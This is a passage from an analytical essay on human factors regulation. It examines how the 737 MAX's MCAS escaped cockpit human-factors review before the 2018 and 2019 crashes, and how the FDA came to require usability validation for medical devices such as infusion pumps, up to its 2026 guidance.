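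The FAA wrote a binding requirement before it had enough human factors specialists to apply it. It had no procedure for delegating human factors findings as it did for other subjects, and Cessna expected that applicants would have to wait for the agency's few experts. The FAA said that it would limit delegation until it and its delegates had gained experience, and that it was still defining the roles of its own human factors specialists. It had listed those roles as unfinished work in 2001, and the team had asked for more specialists in 1996.

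The FAA's argument about cost also shows how harmonization can help a requirement spread. Canada, for example, planned to adopt the rule after the United States. Once one large market adopts a requirement, companies that sell there have to meet it, so a second regulator can follow without adding much to their costs or provoking much resistance. This works only if manufacturers need both markets, and it gives the second regulator little reason to hurry.

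Certification also has less effect on airplanes already in service. A significant change to the cockpit must meet the current rules, but a company can keep following the older ones for parts the change does not affect, or where compliance would be impractical or add little to safety. These exceptions matter most for designs that stay in use for decades, such as the Boeing 737, which first flew in 1967 and which Boeing was at the time updating again as the 737 MAX.

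## The Boeing 737 MAX and the limits of cockpit certification

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX on March 8, 2017, almost four years after it published § 25.1302, its rule on cockpit equipment and pilot error. One 737 MAX crashed on October 29, 2018, and another on March 10, 2019, killing all 346 people aboard the two airplanes. In both accidents, a false sensor reading set off an automatic system that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize such a fault and correct it within seconds, and nobody had assessed the system against § 25.1302.

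### A system missing from the manual

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing's early tests showed that the engines and their housings tended to raise the nose when the airplane was already at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wings stall. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing made aerodynamic changes and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the tail surface the autopilot moved at Nagoya.

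MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack was too high, it moved the stabilizer to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. MCAS relied on only one of the airplane's two angle-of-attack sensors. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) calls this contrary to both engineering principle and an FAA requirement.

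Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds, but in March 2016 it decided to extend the system to low speeds to improve the airplane's behavior near a stall. At about the same time, it removed the description of MCAS from the draft crew operating manual. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, later examined these decisions in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). None of the panel's FAA members had worked on certifying the MAX. The panel found that Boeing had no formal process to ensure that every discipline agreed to the removal, and it considered the missing information critical for pilots.

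### What the crews faced

The Lion Air airplane that crashed in 2018 had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column began to shake at takeoff, warning of a stall, and kept shaking for the whole flight. The left-hand speed and altitude readings disagreed with those on the right. The nose-down movements began when the crew retracted the flaps. The pilots countered several of them before noticing that the stabilizer was moving by itself. The captain cut power to the stabilizer's motor, restored it, and cut it again when the problem returned. The crew worked through three checklists, adjusted the stabilizer by hand and landed safely.

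The next crew, on flight 610 from Jakarta, got the same warnings. The first officer asked a controller to confirm the airplane's altitude and speed. In the last six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots countered each push, but only partly the last few times, and the airplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

The earlier crew's success shows that pilots could control the fault with an existing checklist. But the crew didn't recognize the fault immediately, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would.

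On November 7, 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. It instructed pilots to follow the checklist for a runaway stabilizer, which meant cutting power to the stabilizer's motor and leaving it off. Four months later, as an Ethiopian Airlines flight left Addis Ababa, its left angle-of-attack sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew discussed the cutout switches after the second nose-down movement, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. With the motor off, pilots can move the stabilizer only with a hand wheel, which becomes harder to turn as speed increases and the stabilizer gets farther out of position. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the training program did not specifically cover this.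 About half a minute before the crash, someone apparently restored the power. MCAS moved the stabilizer again and the airplane dived, killing all 157 people aboard.

### Where the four seconds came from

In its guidance, the FAA tells test pilots to wait before they recover from a simulated failure, because an airline pilot would need time to notice it. It often allows one second for recognition and three for reaction. The three seconds date back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported these times.

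Manufacturers appear to have treated this instruction for test pilots as a prediction of how airline pilots would behave. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move 1.08 degrees, which Boeing considered manageable. On the Lion Air flights, the first movement lasted ten seconds, long enough to move the stabilizer two and a half times as far. Boeing did not have to defend the usual recognition time, because manufacturers had to justify only times shorter than one second.

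Research had already given reasons to doubt the response times assumed in the guidance. In FAA studies, general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognize and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study found that working airline pilots also took much longer than assumed, even when they expected the event. Unlike a test pilot, an airline pilot on an ordinary flight does not know which failure is coming or what to do about it.

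The assumption entered the design through the hazard assessment, in which a manufacturer lists the ways a system can fail and classifies the effects as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines how unlikely the failure has to be and how much protection the design needs. Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" because it expected pilots to notice the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier controls, and then correct the fault. The reasoning was somewhat circular. Boeing rated the failure as less serious because pilots would handle it, and that rating reduced the protection required against failures that pilots would have to handle. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had relied on the pilots before it considered removing the hazard or adding warnings, contrary to Boeing's own instructions for safe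 design.

Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, reasoning that the crew would return the stabilizer to its proper position each time. After Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and pilots tried the new version in a simulator, the company kept the same hazard class but did not update the written safety assessment.

A more basic weakness of the simulator trials was that they left out the bad sensor reading that might cause MCAS to activate. Boeing only moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have and watched how pilots responded, so the column did not shake and no speed or altitude warnings appeared. The pilots therefore faced one clear problem, which the accident crews had to pick out from several others. The NTSB points out that FAA guidance let manufacturers assume pilots would respond correctly only if, among other conditions, they designed controls and warnings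 to minimize crew errors. Boeing could hardly show it had done so without testing the warnings together.

At least one result should have prompted further tests. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a test scenario in which one of Boeing's own test pilots took ten seconds to respond, which led to a "catastrophic" outcome. That pilot was probably better prepared for the failure than most airline crews.

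### A new rule on an old airplane

The MAX was the twelfth variant of an airplane the FAA first certified in 1967, so parts of it could keep to older standards. The changed-product rule, § 21.101, generally applies current standards only to the changed parts and the areas those changes affect.

This approach suits a change that affects only one part of the aircraft. The MAX's angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and adding MCAS did not affect them. But a bad reading from one of them could now cause MCAS to move the stabilizer. The rule focused reviews on what a change affects, rather than on the old parts that could affect the change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA and other authorities also review those parts.

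The 737 MAX's certification documents list exceptions to about 40 regulations but none to § 25.1302, which implies that the rule applied to the whole airplane. Boeing applied for certification in June 2012, ten months before the FAA published the rule, so the company probably accepted it voluntarily. Boeing needed European approval anyway, and Europe already had an equivalent rule.

The panel found that Boeing and the FAA applied § 25.1302 only in part. The cockpit did not fully meet § 25.1322, the current rule on crew alerts, and the panel considered the two rules too closely linked for one to apply fully without the other. Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to § 25.1302, so no one assessed it or designed a human factors test for it.

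The panel does not explain why Boeing left MCAS out, but the wording of the rule may explain it. The rule covers equipment that pilots use, and the FAA's circular excludes systems that need little or no human interaction. MCAS was supposed to work without the pilots' involvement, but when it failed, the pilots alone had to work out what was happening and stop it. An engineer who considered only normal operation could therefore have left it out.

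Boeing argued for exceptions to the alerting rule on the grounds that differences between the MAX and the previous 737 could confuse pilots. This had some merit, because consistency prevents errors when people move between similar machines. But the argument depended on MAX pilots having experience on the older model. Air Canada bought the MAX as its first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone directly to the MAX.

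The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that two crashes of a "compliant airplane" showed that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. But the airplane may not have been compliant. The committee's own fact sheet says that MCAS's reliance on a single sensor broke an FAA requirement, and no one had checked MCAS against § 25.1302. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did find that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product process. That process let them add an important new function without a human factors review.

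### Who was in a position to object

The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers. It delegated certification work to a Boeing organization of about 1,500 people. The FAA initially let that organization accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans and later handed over more. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated those too. The agency had very few human factors specialists in its certification offices nationwide, 23 years after its own team had asked for more.

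Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but the information was scattered among documents and groups, and Boeing had not updated some of the documents to cover low speeds. The FAA received the hazard summary only when it was about to authorize its own flight tests, too late to influence the design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The panel had the benefit of hindsight, but it could identify a specific question the FAA would probably have asked about what could happen when Boeing used the stabilizer in a new way.

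The panel also found signs of "undue pressure" on Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. If these employees had trouble with an issue, they had to try to resolve it inside Boeing before involving the FAA's experts.

Training requirements gave Boeing another reason to keep changes small. One of its design objectives was that pilots of the previous 737 would need only FAA Level B training, which does not require a simulator. Avoiding simulator sessions saves airlines money, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per airplane if its pilots needed them. Any new function that pilots had to practice handling would threaten this objective.

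The FAA raised the concern that the changes together might require more than Level B training, even if none did alone. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for counting cumulative effects and that the FAA's guidance didn't require it. The FAA accepted this answer on January 26, 2016, about two months before Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low speeds. The FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of what MCAS did, partly because the draft manual no longer described it.

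In the House report, Democratic staff accused the FAA of regulatory capture and Boeing of withholding crucial information. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, Republicans on the committee called it "partisan". The international panel used milder language but independently supported many of the same points about delegation, scattered information and untested assumptions.

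On paper, human factors had a formal place in the MAX program. A binding rule applied, Boeing had to show compliance, and the FAA could withhold the certificate. But these requirements covered MCAS only if someone first decided that it was a human factors matter. Boeing decided that it was not, and had commercial reasons to prefer that answer. Once MCAS was outside the review, Boeing did not have to produce evidence on it, and nothing prompted the FAA's few human factors specialists to ask for any.

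### What has become binding since

The United States grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, and allowed it to fly again in November 2020. In its review of the redesigned airplane, the FAA addressed MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its repeated activations and how far it could move the stabilizer. The new version of MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once for each high reading. The FAA also listed compliance reports under § 25.1302 as part of the redesign work. Pilots now had to train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had tried to avoid.

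In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. One of its human factors provisions ordered the FAA to begin an expert review of the assumptions that the agency and manufacturers make about pilots. The review had to cover response times, failures that trigger several conflicting warnings, differences in training around the world, and the combined effects of new and unchanged systems. Each of these had mattered in the MAX accidents. However, the provision places the duty on the FAA and does not replace the four-second figure with a better one.

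The act also barred the FAA from certifying a large airplane without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Two MAX models, the 737-7 and 737-10, were going to miss that deadline. Congress then changed the law so that the requirement applies only to designs for which the manufacturer applied for certification on or after December 27, 2020, according to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). The two models were exempt because Boeing had applied earlier.

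In return, the 2022 law requires two improvements, or their equivalents, on every MAX. One is an additional, calculated source of angle-of-attack information to help guard against a bad sensor. The other is a way for pilots to turn off stall and overspeed warnings, so that a crew with a false warning does not have to fly with a shaking column, as the first Lion Air crew did. The deadlines run from the certification of the 737-10 on October 20, 2026. From October 2027, a newly built MAX cannot receive its airworthiness certificate without the improvements, and from October 2029 no MAX may fly without them (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

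Recommendations for better ways to test assumptions about pilots have had less legal force. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop such methods with industry and human factors experts and write them into its regulations and guidance, but the NTSB cannot compel the FAA to do so. In *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association reviewed this and other advice and made 15 recommendations, on subjects including response times, human error analysis and the choice of pilots for tests.

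The group found no guidance on how to validate a hazard assessment's assumptions about crews. It proposed that industry create a method for recording each assumption, tracing where the design relies on it, and testing it with a representative set of pilots. The tests should include the other alerts that a failure sets off, even those from unchanged parts of the airplane. For MCAS, this would have meant giving ordinary airline crews a false sensor reading and seeing how long they took to find the cause. The choice of pilots matters because, as the Joint Authorities Technical Review found, neither Boeing's test pilots nor the FAA's evaluation pilots were typical of airline crews.

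These proposals are voluntary unless a regulator adopts them. The GAMA group also concluded that existing guidance or methods covered many of the official recommendations. This may be true, but it is not very reassuring, because the FAA's circular on § 25.1302 already told manufacturers to consider systems in combination, and Boeing had not applied it to MCAS.

The FAA has at least changed how it handles the MAX. When it certified the 737-7 in August 2026, it said that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on human factors and crew alerting. That level of attention could change with the FAA's priorities and staff. The crew-alerting law is harder to avoid because it specifies the airplane, the equipment and the deadlines, so Boeing cannot decide whether it applies. But the law addresses only hazards that Congress already knew about. For the next new function that pilots are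 not expected to notice, protection still depends on someone recognizing that § 25.1302 applies.

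## Medical devices: from recall statistics to testing with users before sale

Until 1997, US quality rules for medical devices covered manufacturing but not design. A factory could follow every rule and still produce a pump whose screen misled nurses. The FDA won authority over design largely by counting recalls. It later began expecting makers of riskier devices to test them with nurses, patients or other users before selling them.

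### An anesthesia standard and a count of recalls

Peter Carstensen, a systems engineer, joined the FDA in 1974, two years before Congress gave the agency broad powers over medical devices. A committee was then writing a standard for anesthesia gas machines. It had settled about 80% of the requirements and was starting on those concerning the user. Carstensen showed the members MIL-STD-1472, the military's human engineering standard, as he recalled in MD&DI's *Human Factors Roundtable Part I* (2001). This led the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes voluntary standards for devices, to form a human factors committee.

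The FDA's first manufacturing rules, from 1978, did not cover design. Carstensen recalled that the agency began to discuss adding design after a serious anesthesia accident around 1984, when congressional hearings revealed how often human error contributed to such accidents. But the FDA needed a new law to regulate design, and to get one it needed evidence about devices in general.

In January 1990 the FDA published a study of companies' voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. It attributed about 44% of the quality problems behind the recalls to design faults, which adequate controls might have prevented. The faulty products ranged from patient chair lifts to pacemakers and ventilators, according to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996).

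The 44% includes design faults such as overheating circuits as well as confusing dials, so it does not measure use error. Dick Sawyer, a human factors scientist at the FDA, said at the 2001 roundtable that a case-by-case look at the recalls had shown many errors "induced by bad design", but he gave no number. Recall counts also don't measure how often devices harm people. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* counted 1,635 recalls in fiscal years 1983 to 1988, and only 48 were in the most serious class. The FDA often did not hear about problems. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989) found that in any given year, only about a quarter of the manufacturers that the FDA expected to report problems did so.

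These gaps did little to weaken the FDA's argument. The agency had to show that its existing rules could not catch a large share of bad devices, and factory inspections could not catch design faults. In November 1990 Congress passed the Safe Medical Devices Act, which let the FDA regulate design before production. Sawyer said that the recall study had given the agency leverage, but that its device center still had to fight very hard to get the word "design" into the act.

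### How much Therac-25 counted

This official history leaves out the Therac-25 accidents, the best-known device accidents of the period. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died. In two of the accidents, the operator typed the wrong treatment mode and quickly corrected it. The software did not fully register the correction, and an intense beam reached the patient without the equipment that should have spread it out. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54". Operators had seen many harmless malfunctions, and they could resume treatment by pressing a single key. The designers had also relied on software for protection that hardware interlocks had provided in earlier models.

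All six overdoses happened during the years the recall study covered. But when the FDA explained the background to its 1996 design rule, it cited the recall study, a similar report by its parent department's inspector general and a later study of software recalls, and did not mention Therac-25. Carstensen also left it out when he listed the crucial events behind the agency's human factors program. His list consisted of the anesthesia accident, the hearings and several studies of medical error.

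Officials may still have had Therac-25 in mind. The software study found that design-related errors caused over 90% of software-related device failures, usually because the company had not validated the software before production, and Therac-25 was an obvious example of what could follow. But six overdoses from one model showed only that such a failure can kill. A rule for the whole industry needed evidence that design faults were common in devices as different as chair lifts and pacemakers, so Therac-25 probably counted for much less than the recall data.

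### A rule that never names human factors

On October 7, 1996, the FDA issued its design-control regulation, which sets out the steps a company must carry out and document while it develops a device. The company plans the work, writes down the requirements, and then checks whether the device meets them, which is called verification. It must also validate the device by checking whether it suits the people who will use it, and a pump that passed verification can fail this second check.

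The regulation does not use the term "human factors". FDA's *Human Factors Implications of the New GMP Rule* describes the need for human factors work as "implicit" in three of its passages. The first is on requirements, which must cover what the device is for, "including the needs of the users and patient", as the page quotes it. The second is on verification. The third, on validation, requires companies to test production units under real or simulated conditions of use and to analyze risks. The FDA reasoned that a company cannot meet users' needs without studying users, and that a risk analysis should include users' mistakes.

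The regulation had to cover everything from dental syringes to heart valves, so the FDA set out a general framework and left companies to fill in the details. The drawback was that a company could ask two friendly surgeons for their opinion and believe it had complied.

The rule took effect on June 1, 1997, but for the first year inspectors recorded problems with design controls on a separate form and took no action over them. Afterward, a sample of inspections suggested that somewhat more than half of companies were doing human factors work, though Sawyer admitted that the FDA did not know how well. Carstensen said in 2001 that a company that ignored the requirement ran little risk of discovery, because the field staff was too small and many reviewers knew little about human factors. An earlier audit, GAO's *Medical Technology*, had found that training and job assignments severely limited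 what inspectors knew about complex devices. The FDA's human factors group dated from 1993 and had started with about four people.

### Infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a rate that a nurse, or sometimes the patient, programs. From 2005 through 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of injuries and other adverse events associated with these pumps. The reports included more than 500 deaths, according to FDAnews' *FDA Targets Infusion Pumps in First Classwide Action* (2010). Companies carried out 87 recalls over the same period, 14 of them in the most serious class, meaning that the pump would probably cause serious harm or death.

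A report does not prove that the pump caused the harm, and US hospitals and other healthcare facilities had more than two million of the pumps in 2006. But similar faults kept appearing in different companies' products. FDA's *White Paper* (2010) describes two that could give a patient the wrong dose:

- On one pump, a software fault called "key bounce" sometimes registered a single press of the zero key as two, so that 10 could become 100.
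- On others, the screen did not make clear whether to enter the patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. A nurse who entered 154 pounds as 154 kilograms would give a 70-kilogram patient 2.2 times the intended dose of any drug prescribed by weight.

The key bounce is a malfunction, and the confusion over units is a use error that the design made likely. In a hospital's records, either could look like a nurse typing the wrong number. The FDA concluded that many of the reported events came from flaws in design and engineering, which either caused the problem directly or contributed to a user's error.

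The agency conceded that dealing with each pump separately had not worked. In April 2010 it acted against a whole class of devices for the first time. It wrote to all manufacturers, offered to check their software for programming errors, and published draft guidance asking for far more evidence before sale, including tests suited to the place where people would use the pump. It also planned to turn the guidance into a regulation, so that makers of new and existing pumps would have to follow it or do something equivalent.

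The final version, in December 2014, was still nonbinding. In it, the FDA asks for a human factors validation report and lists many ways in which use can go wrong. For example, nurses may bypass a pump's dose limits if the limits don't fit the treatment, and if they have to do this often, they may stop reading the warnings. The FDA notes that such hazards can exist even when a pump works exactly as specified, which is why an engineer's bench test can miss them.

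Guidance of this kind has force because the FDA controls entry to the market. Most infusion pumps reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the company shows that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to prove safety and effectiveness more directly. A pump maker may use a different method from the one in the guidance to show that nurses can use its pump safely, but it cannot sell the pump until the FDA is satisfied.

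The FDA extended this approach to other devices over the same years. In June 2011 it published draft guidance on human factors to replace its advice from 2000. The draft drew more than 600 comments, and an FDA specialist promised that the final version would be much more specific about which devices it covered (Citeline's *FDA To Clarify Scope Of Devices Covered By Human Factors Guidance*). In February 2016 the FDA published the final guidance, along with a draft list of 16 device types whose makers should almost always submit human factors data (Medtech Insight's *FDA Details When Human Factors Testing Is A Must*). The list included anesthesia machines, defibrillators and implanted infusion pumps. RAPS reported that the FDA had chosen the 16 types from problem reports and recalls, so recall data now helped decide which products needed testing with users.

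### One pump, from risk analysis to final test

Suppose a company is designing a bedside pump with a touch screen where a nurse selects a drug and enters the patient's weight and the dose per kilogram. Under the FDA's guidance, the company would go through five stages.

**Use-related risk analysis.** The company lists everything that users do with the pump, including cleaning it and changing its battery. For each task it asks what could go wrong, what harm could follow and how the design could prevent it. It also looks up known problems in complaints about its older pumps, in recalls and in the FDA's public database of adverse events. Part of the analysis might look like this:

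| Task | Possible use error | Possible harm | Change to the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the weight | Nurse enters pounds instead of kilograms | Overdose | Show the unit in large type and question unlikely weights |
| Start the infusion | Nurse presses "Enter" and assumes that the infusion has begun | Patient gets no drug | Use one clearly labeled button, and show that the drug is flowing |
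| Clear air from the tubing | Nurse leaves the tubing connected to the patient | Unplanned dose | Require the nurse to confirm that the tubing is disconnected |
| Dim the screen | Nurse picks the wrong brightness | None that is serious | None needed |

**Critical tasks.** The first three tasks in the table are critical because a mistake could cause serious harm. Engineers usually define risk as a combination of a harm's severity and its likelihood. For use errors, the FDA gives more weight to severity, because nobody can estimate the likelihood well in advance, and designers often don't anticipate an error until they see someone make it. A company therefore cannot drop a dangerous task from the list by predicting that nurses will rarely get it wrong.

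**Formative studies** are trials that the company runs while it can still change the design. It might first show a few nurses drawings of the screens and ask what they would press, then move on to a working prototype and a mannequin. The trials can be small and informal. Even employees may take part, though they may know the product too well to make a newcomer's mistakes. If several nurses press "Enter" and walk away, the company can combine the two buttons and try again the following week.

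When the design is final, the company runs a formal validation test with at least 15 nurses, plus 15 patients if the pump is also for home use. The room should resemble a ward, with dim light, other alarms and interruptions if nurses would face them there. The nurses get the same training as customers would, then wait at least an hour, and sometimes a day or more, before the test, because people forget what they have learned. They may consult the manual, but nobody tells them to.

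The company decides in advance what counts as success on each task. Observers record errors and close calls, in which a nurse makes a mistake but corrects it before it would cause harm. They time a task only if speed matters to the patient. Afterward, an interviewer asks each nurse about every problem. The interviews can reveal difficulties the observers missed, though some nurses will not have noticed their own mistakes.

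The FDA illustrates the analysis with an invented example. Three participants start to clear an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. In interviews, they say the options on the screen confused them, and two participants who made no error say the same. The company redesigns the screen and repeats the test, and nobody makes the error. If the company had only set a pass mark, it would have ignored the two who nearly made the error, and it might have accepted the three errors as well.

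**Residual risk.** The company has to show that it cannot practicably reduce the remaining risk any further and that the pump's benefits outweigh it. The FDA does not accept a promise to fix a serious flaw in the next version. It also rejects a plan for more training or a clearer manual unless the company has tested that remedy. But it accepts that design has limits. In another of its examples, people testing their blood sugar skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They have read the warning and understand the risk, but say "that's just not how I do it". A further change to the meter would probably not alter this habit, so the FDA would accept the risk.

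### What 15 users can reveal

Suppose each user has a probability *p* of running into a certain problem. One user avoids it with probability 1 − *p*, and all 15 avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>15</sup>. The probability that at least one user will run into it during the test is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>15</sup>.

| Share of users who run into the problem | Chance of seeing it with 15 users | Chance of seeing it with 30 users |
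|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 79% | 96% |
| 5% | 54% | 79% |
| 1% | 14% | 26% |

The test finds common problems well but often misses rare ones. The company would need 299 participants for a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects one user in a hundred. Even if none of the 15 nurses makes a certain error, the share of all nurses who would make it could be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level.

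The FDA does not base its minimum on this formula. It objects that nobody knows *p* beforehand, that *p* varies from person to person, and that meeting one problem can make another more or less likely. Even with variation between people, the formula would still hold with the average value of *p* if the participants were a random sample of all users. But companies test the people they can recruit. If the text on the screen is hard to read mainly for nurses over fifty, and few of them volunteer, the real chance of finding the problem is lower than the figure in the table.

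The agency relies instead on an experiment by Laura Faulkner (2003), in which 60 people with varying experience used the same software. She drew 100 samples of each size from their results. Samples of 15 people found 97% of the known problems on average, and 90% in the worst case. Doubling the sample to 30 raised the average only to 99%. This supports 15 as a sensible compromise, but the study tested only one piece of software. The "known" problems were also only those the study identified, so the percentages leave out any problem too rare to affect at least one of the 60 people.

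The FDA describes the validation test as mainly qualitative. It is meant to find which part of the design causes trouble and why, rather than to estimate an error rate. Fifteen people is a reasonable number for that purpose, but a pump can still pass with a flaw that affects one nurse in a hundred, and in a large hospital system the flaw will eventually affect someone. Protection against such flaws depends more on changing the design to remove hazards identified in the risk analysis, whether or not anyone in the test encounters them, and on hospitals reporting problems after the sale.

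### What changed in 2026

By 2026 many companies were still unsure when they had to send the FDA human factors data, especially for 510(k) submissions. On May 29 the agency issued final guidance on the question, which applies to submissions received from August 1. It replaced a 2022 draft, which had itself replaced the list of 16 device types. Instead of naming devices, the new guidance sorts submissions into three categories, which two FDA specialists explained at a town hall in July (FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026)):

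| Category | When it applies | What the company submits | The FDA's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A changed device, with no effect on its users, uses, interface, training or labeling | A conclusion and a short summary | Software that detects lesions gets a better algorithm behind the same screen |
| 2 | No critical tasks are new or affected, or there are good reasons not to submit a new test | A detailed justification | An implanted pump gets a larger reservoir |
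| 3 | Critical tasks are new or affected, and the company should submit a new test | A full report with the validation test | The same pump's programmer changes from a monochrome screen to a color touch screen |

Under the 2022 draft, any new device with critical tasks would have gone into the third category, as would any modified device whose changes affected critical tasks. The final version adds a question about whether the interface is complex, whether similar ones have a history of use errors, and whether existing protections are adequate. For example, a lancet for drawing a drop of blood involves critical tasks, but it is simple and resembles others that people already use, so its maker can now explain why a new test is unnecessary.

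This is a relaxation for some products, but the FDA's specialists stressed that the categories determine only what a company submits, not how thoroughly it should test. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions*, advises companies to have their test results ready anyway, because in her firm's experience reviewers expect to see them. She adds that the FDA now asks every applicant for a human factors category on the electronic submission form, which could lead to more testing overall.

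On August 3 the FDA made modest revisions to its 2016 guidance, the first since it was issued. The agency updated the definitions, shortened the section on documentation and removed a model report, because the May guidance now covers what to submit. Its expectations about critical tasks, design changes and validation tests stayed the same, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

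The more important legal change had come in February, when the international quality standard ISO 13485 replaced the FDA's own design-control text. For almost thirty years the agency had relied on a phrase about the needs of users to justify asking for human factors work. ISO 13485 explicitly requires companies to include usability among the requirements for a design, and this is now binding in the US. An inspector who finds nothing about usability in a company's design records can cite that clause.

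The standard still does not tell a company to test 15 nurses, or to run a validation test for any particular product. At the town hall, the FDA said that it neither requires human factors processes for specific devices nor exempts devices from them by definition. Companies covered by the clause have to decide, under their own procedures, when to run a validation test. The details remain in guidance and in three voluntary standards that the FDA recognizes:

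- ISO 14971 sets out how to manage a device's risks in general.
- IEC 62366-1 describes the process of usability engineering. It resembles the FDA's guidance but calls the validation test a "summative evaluation", as the Johner Institute notes.
- ANSI/AAMI HE75 is a large reference work on the design itself, including controls, displays and alarms.

The last two divide the subject much as the US military did in 1968, with one document for the developer's work and another for the product's features.

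### Whether devices became safer

The available figures do not show whether these requirements protected patients. The FDA (2014) reported that annual device recalls rose by 97% between fiscal years 2003 and 2012. It attributed the rise to greater awareness among companies and its own safety efforts, and called the result a benefit to public health. That may be right, since companies that look harder for faults will find more of them. But more recalls could also mean worse devices, and the FDA would presumably have welcomed a fall in recalls too.

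Adverse event reports have a similar weakness. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* explains that the 1990 act that gave the FDA power over design also required hospitals and nursing homes to report problems. So comparing reports from before and after the act would mix changes in the devices with changes in who had to report.

*Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* examined the 113 recalls from 2005 through 2009 that the FDA considered most dangerous. Companies had brought 71% of those devices to market through the 510(k) procedure and 19% through premarket approval. Because far more devices go through 510(k), the less strict route, these percentages alone do not show whether stricter review prevents dangerous faults. The recalls also covered faults of every kind, not only those that lead to use errors.

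FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports that the agency inspected all 20 registered infusion pump manufacturers from November 2011 onward and saw their inspection results improve. In a trial covering 30 submissions, manufacturers organized their evidence as a "safety assurance case", a structured argument that the design deals with each hazard. They took longer to answer the FDA's questions, but they withdrew fewer submissions and the FDA cleared more pumps. The agency does not report whether fewer patients received the wrong dose.

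The devices were also changing. Matthew Weinger, an anesthesiologist who co-chaired AAMI's human factors committee, said in 2001 that usability had worsened somewhat since the late 1980s. Designers had refined mechanical anesthesia machines over forty years, and manufacturers were now replacing the familiar controls with computers. If he was right, human factors work could have prevented many errors while the total number still rose. Recall counts don't measure how often nurses make a given mistake per infusion, so a useful study would compare that rate on pumps designed before and after the requirements.

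### When validation becomes paperwork

A company can treat the validation test as a form to complete just before submission. The model report in the FDA's 2016 guidance did little to discourage this, since it opened with the conclusion that the device "has been found to be safe and effective" and left a blank for the product's name. The FDA removed the model report in August 2026, but Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, notes that the recommended structure has effectively moved to the May guidance. After the revision, the consultancy mostly advised companies to update the wording of their procedures and templates.

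A test with real users is harder to reduce to a formality than a checklist, because it shows whether a nurse starts the infusion. The FDA also asks companies to identify the cause of every serious error and to test again when they change the design. But the company chooses the participants, writes the scenarios and interprets the results. It may call an error a "test artifact", meaning that the test conditions caused it and it would not happen in a hospital. This is sometimes true, as in one of the FDA's examples, where a participant fails to check an expiration date because he doesn't expect anyone to give him expired supplies in a test. The agency warns that many such explanations in a report may mean the test was unrealistic and the company should repeat it.

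The FDA usually reads a summary of the test results rather than the raw data, so it has more influence if it sees the plan first. It encourages companies to submit a draft test protocol for comment but doesn't require it. A reviewer who reads the draft can object that the room is too quiet or that the nurses are too experienced while the company can still change the test.

The list of critical tasks deserves the closest attention, because the company writes that too. If it decides that a mistake on some task could not cause serious harm, that task may never be tested, much as nobody examined MCAS once Boeing left it out of the human factors review. The FDA has two partial safeguards. For submissions in the third category, it asks for an analysis of all user tasks, so a reviewer can question why the company left one off the critical list. Test participants also work through whole sequences,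 such as setting up a pump and starting an infusion, while observers record any errors, which may reveal a danger in a step the company considered harmless.

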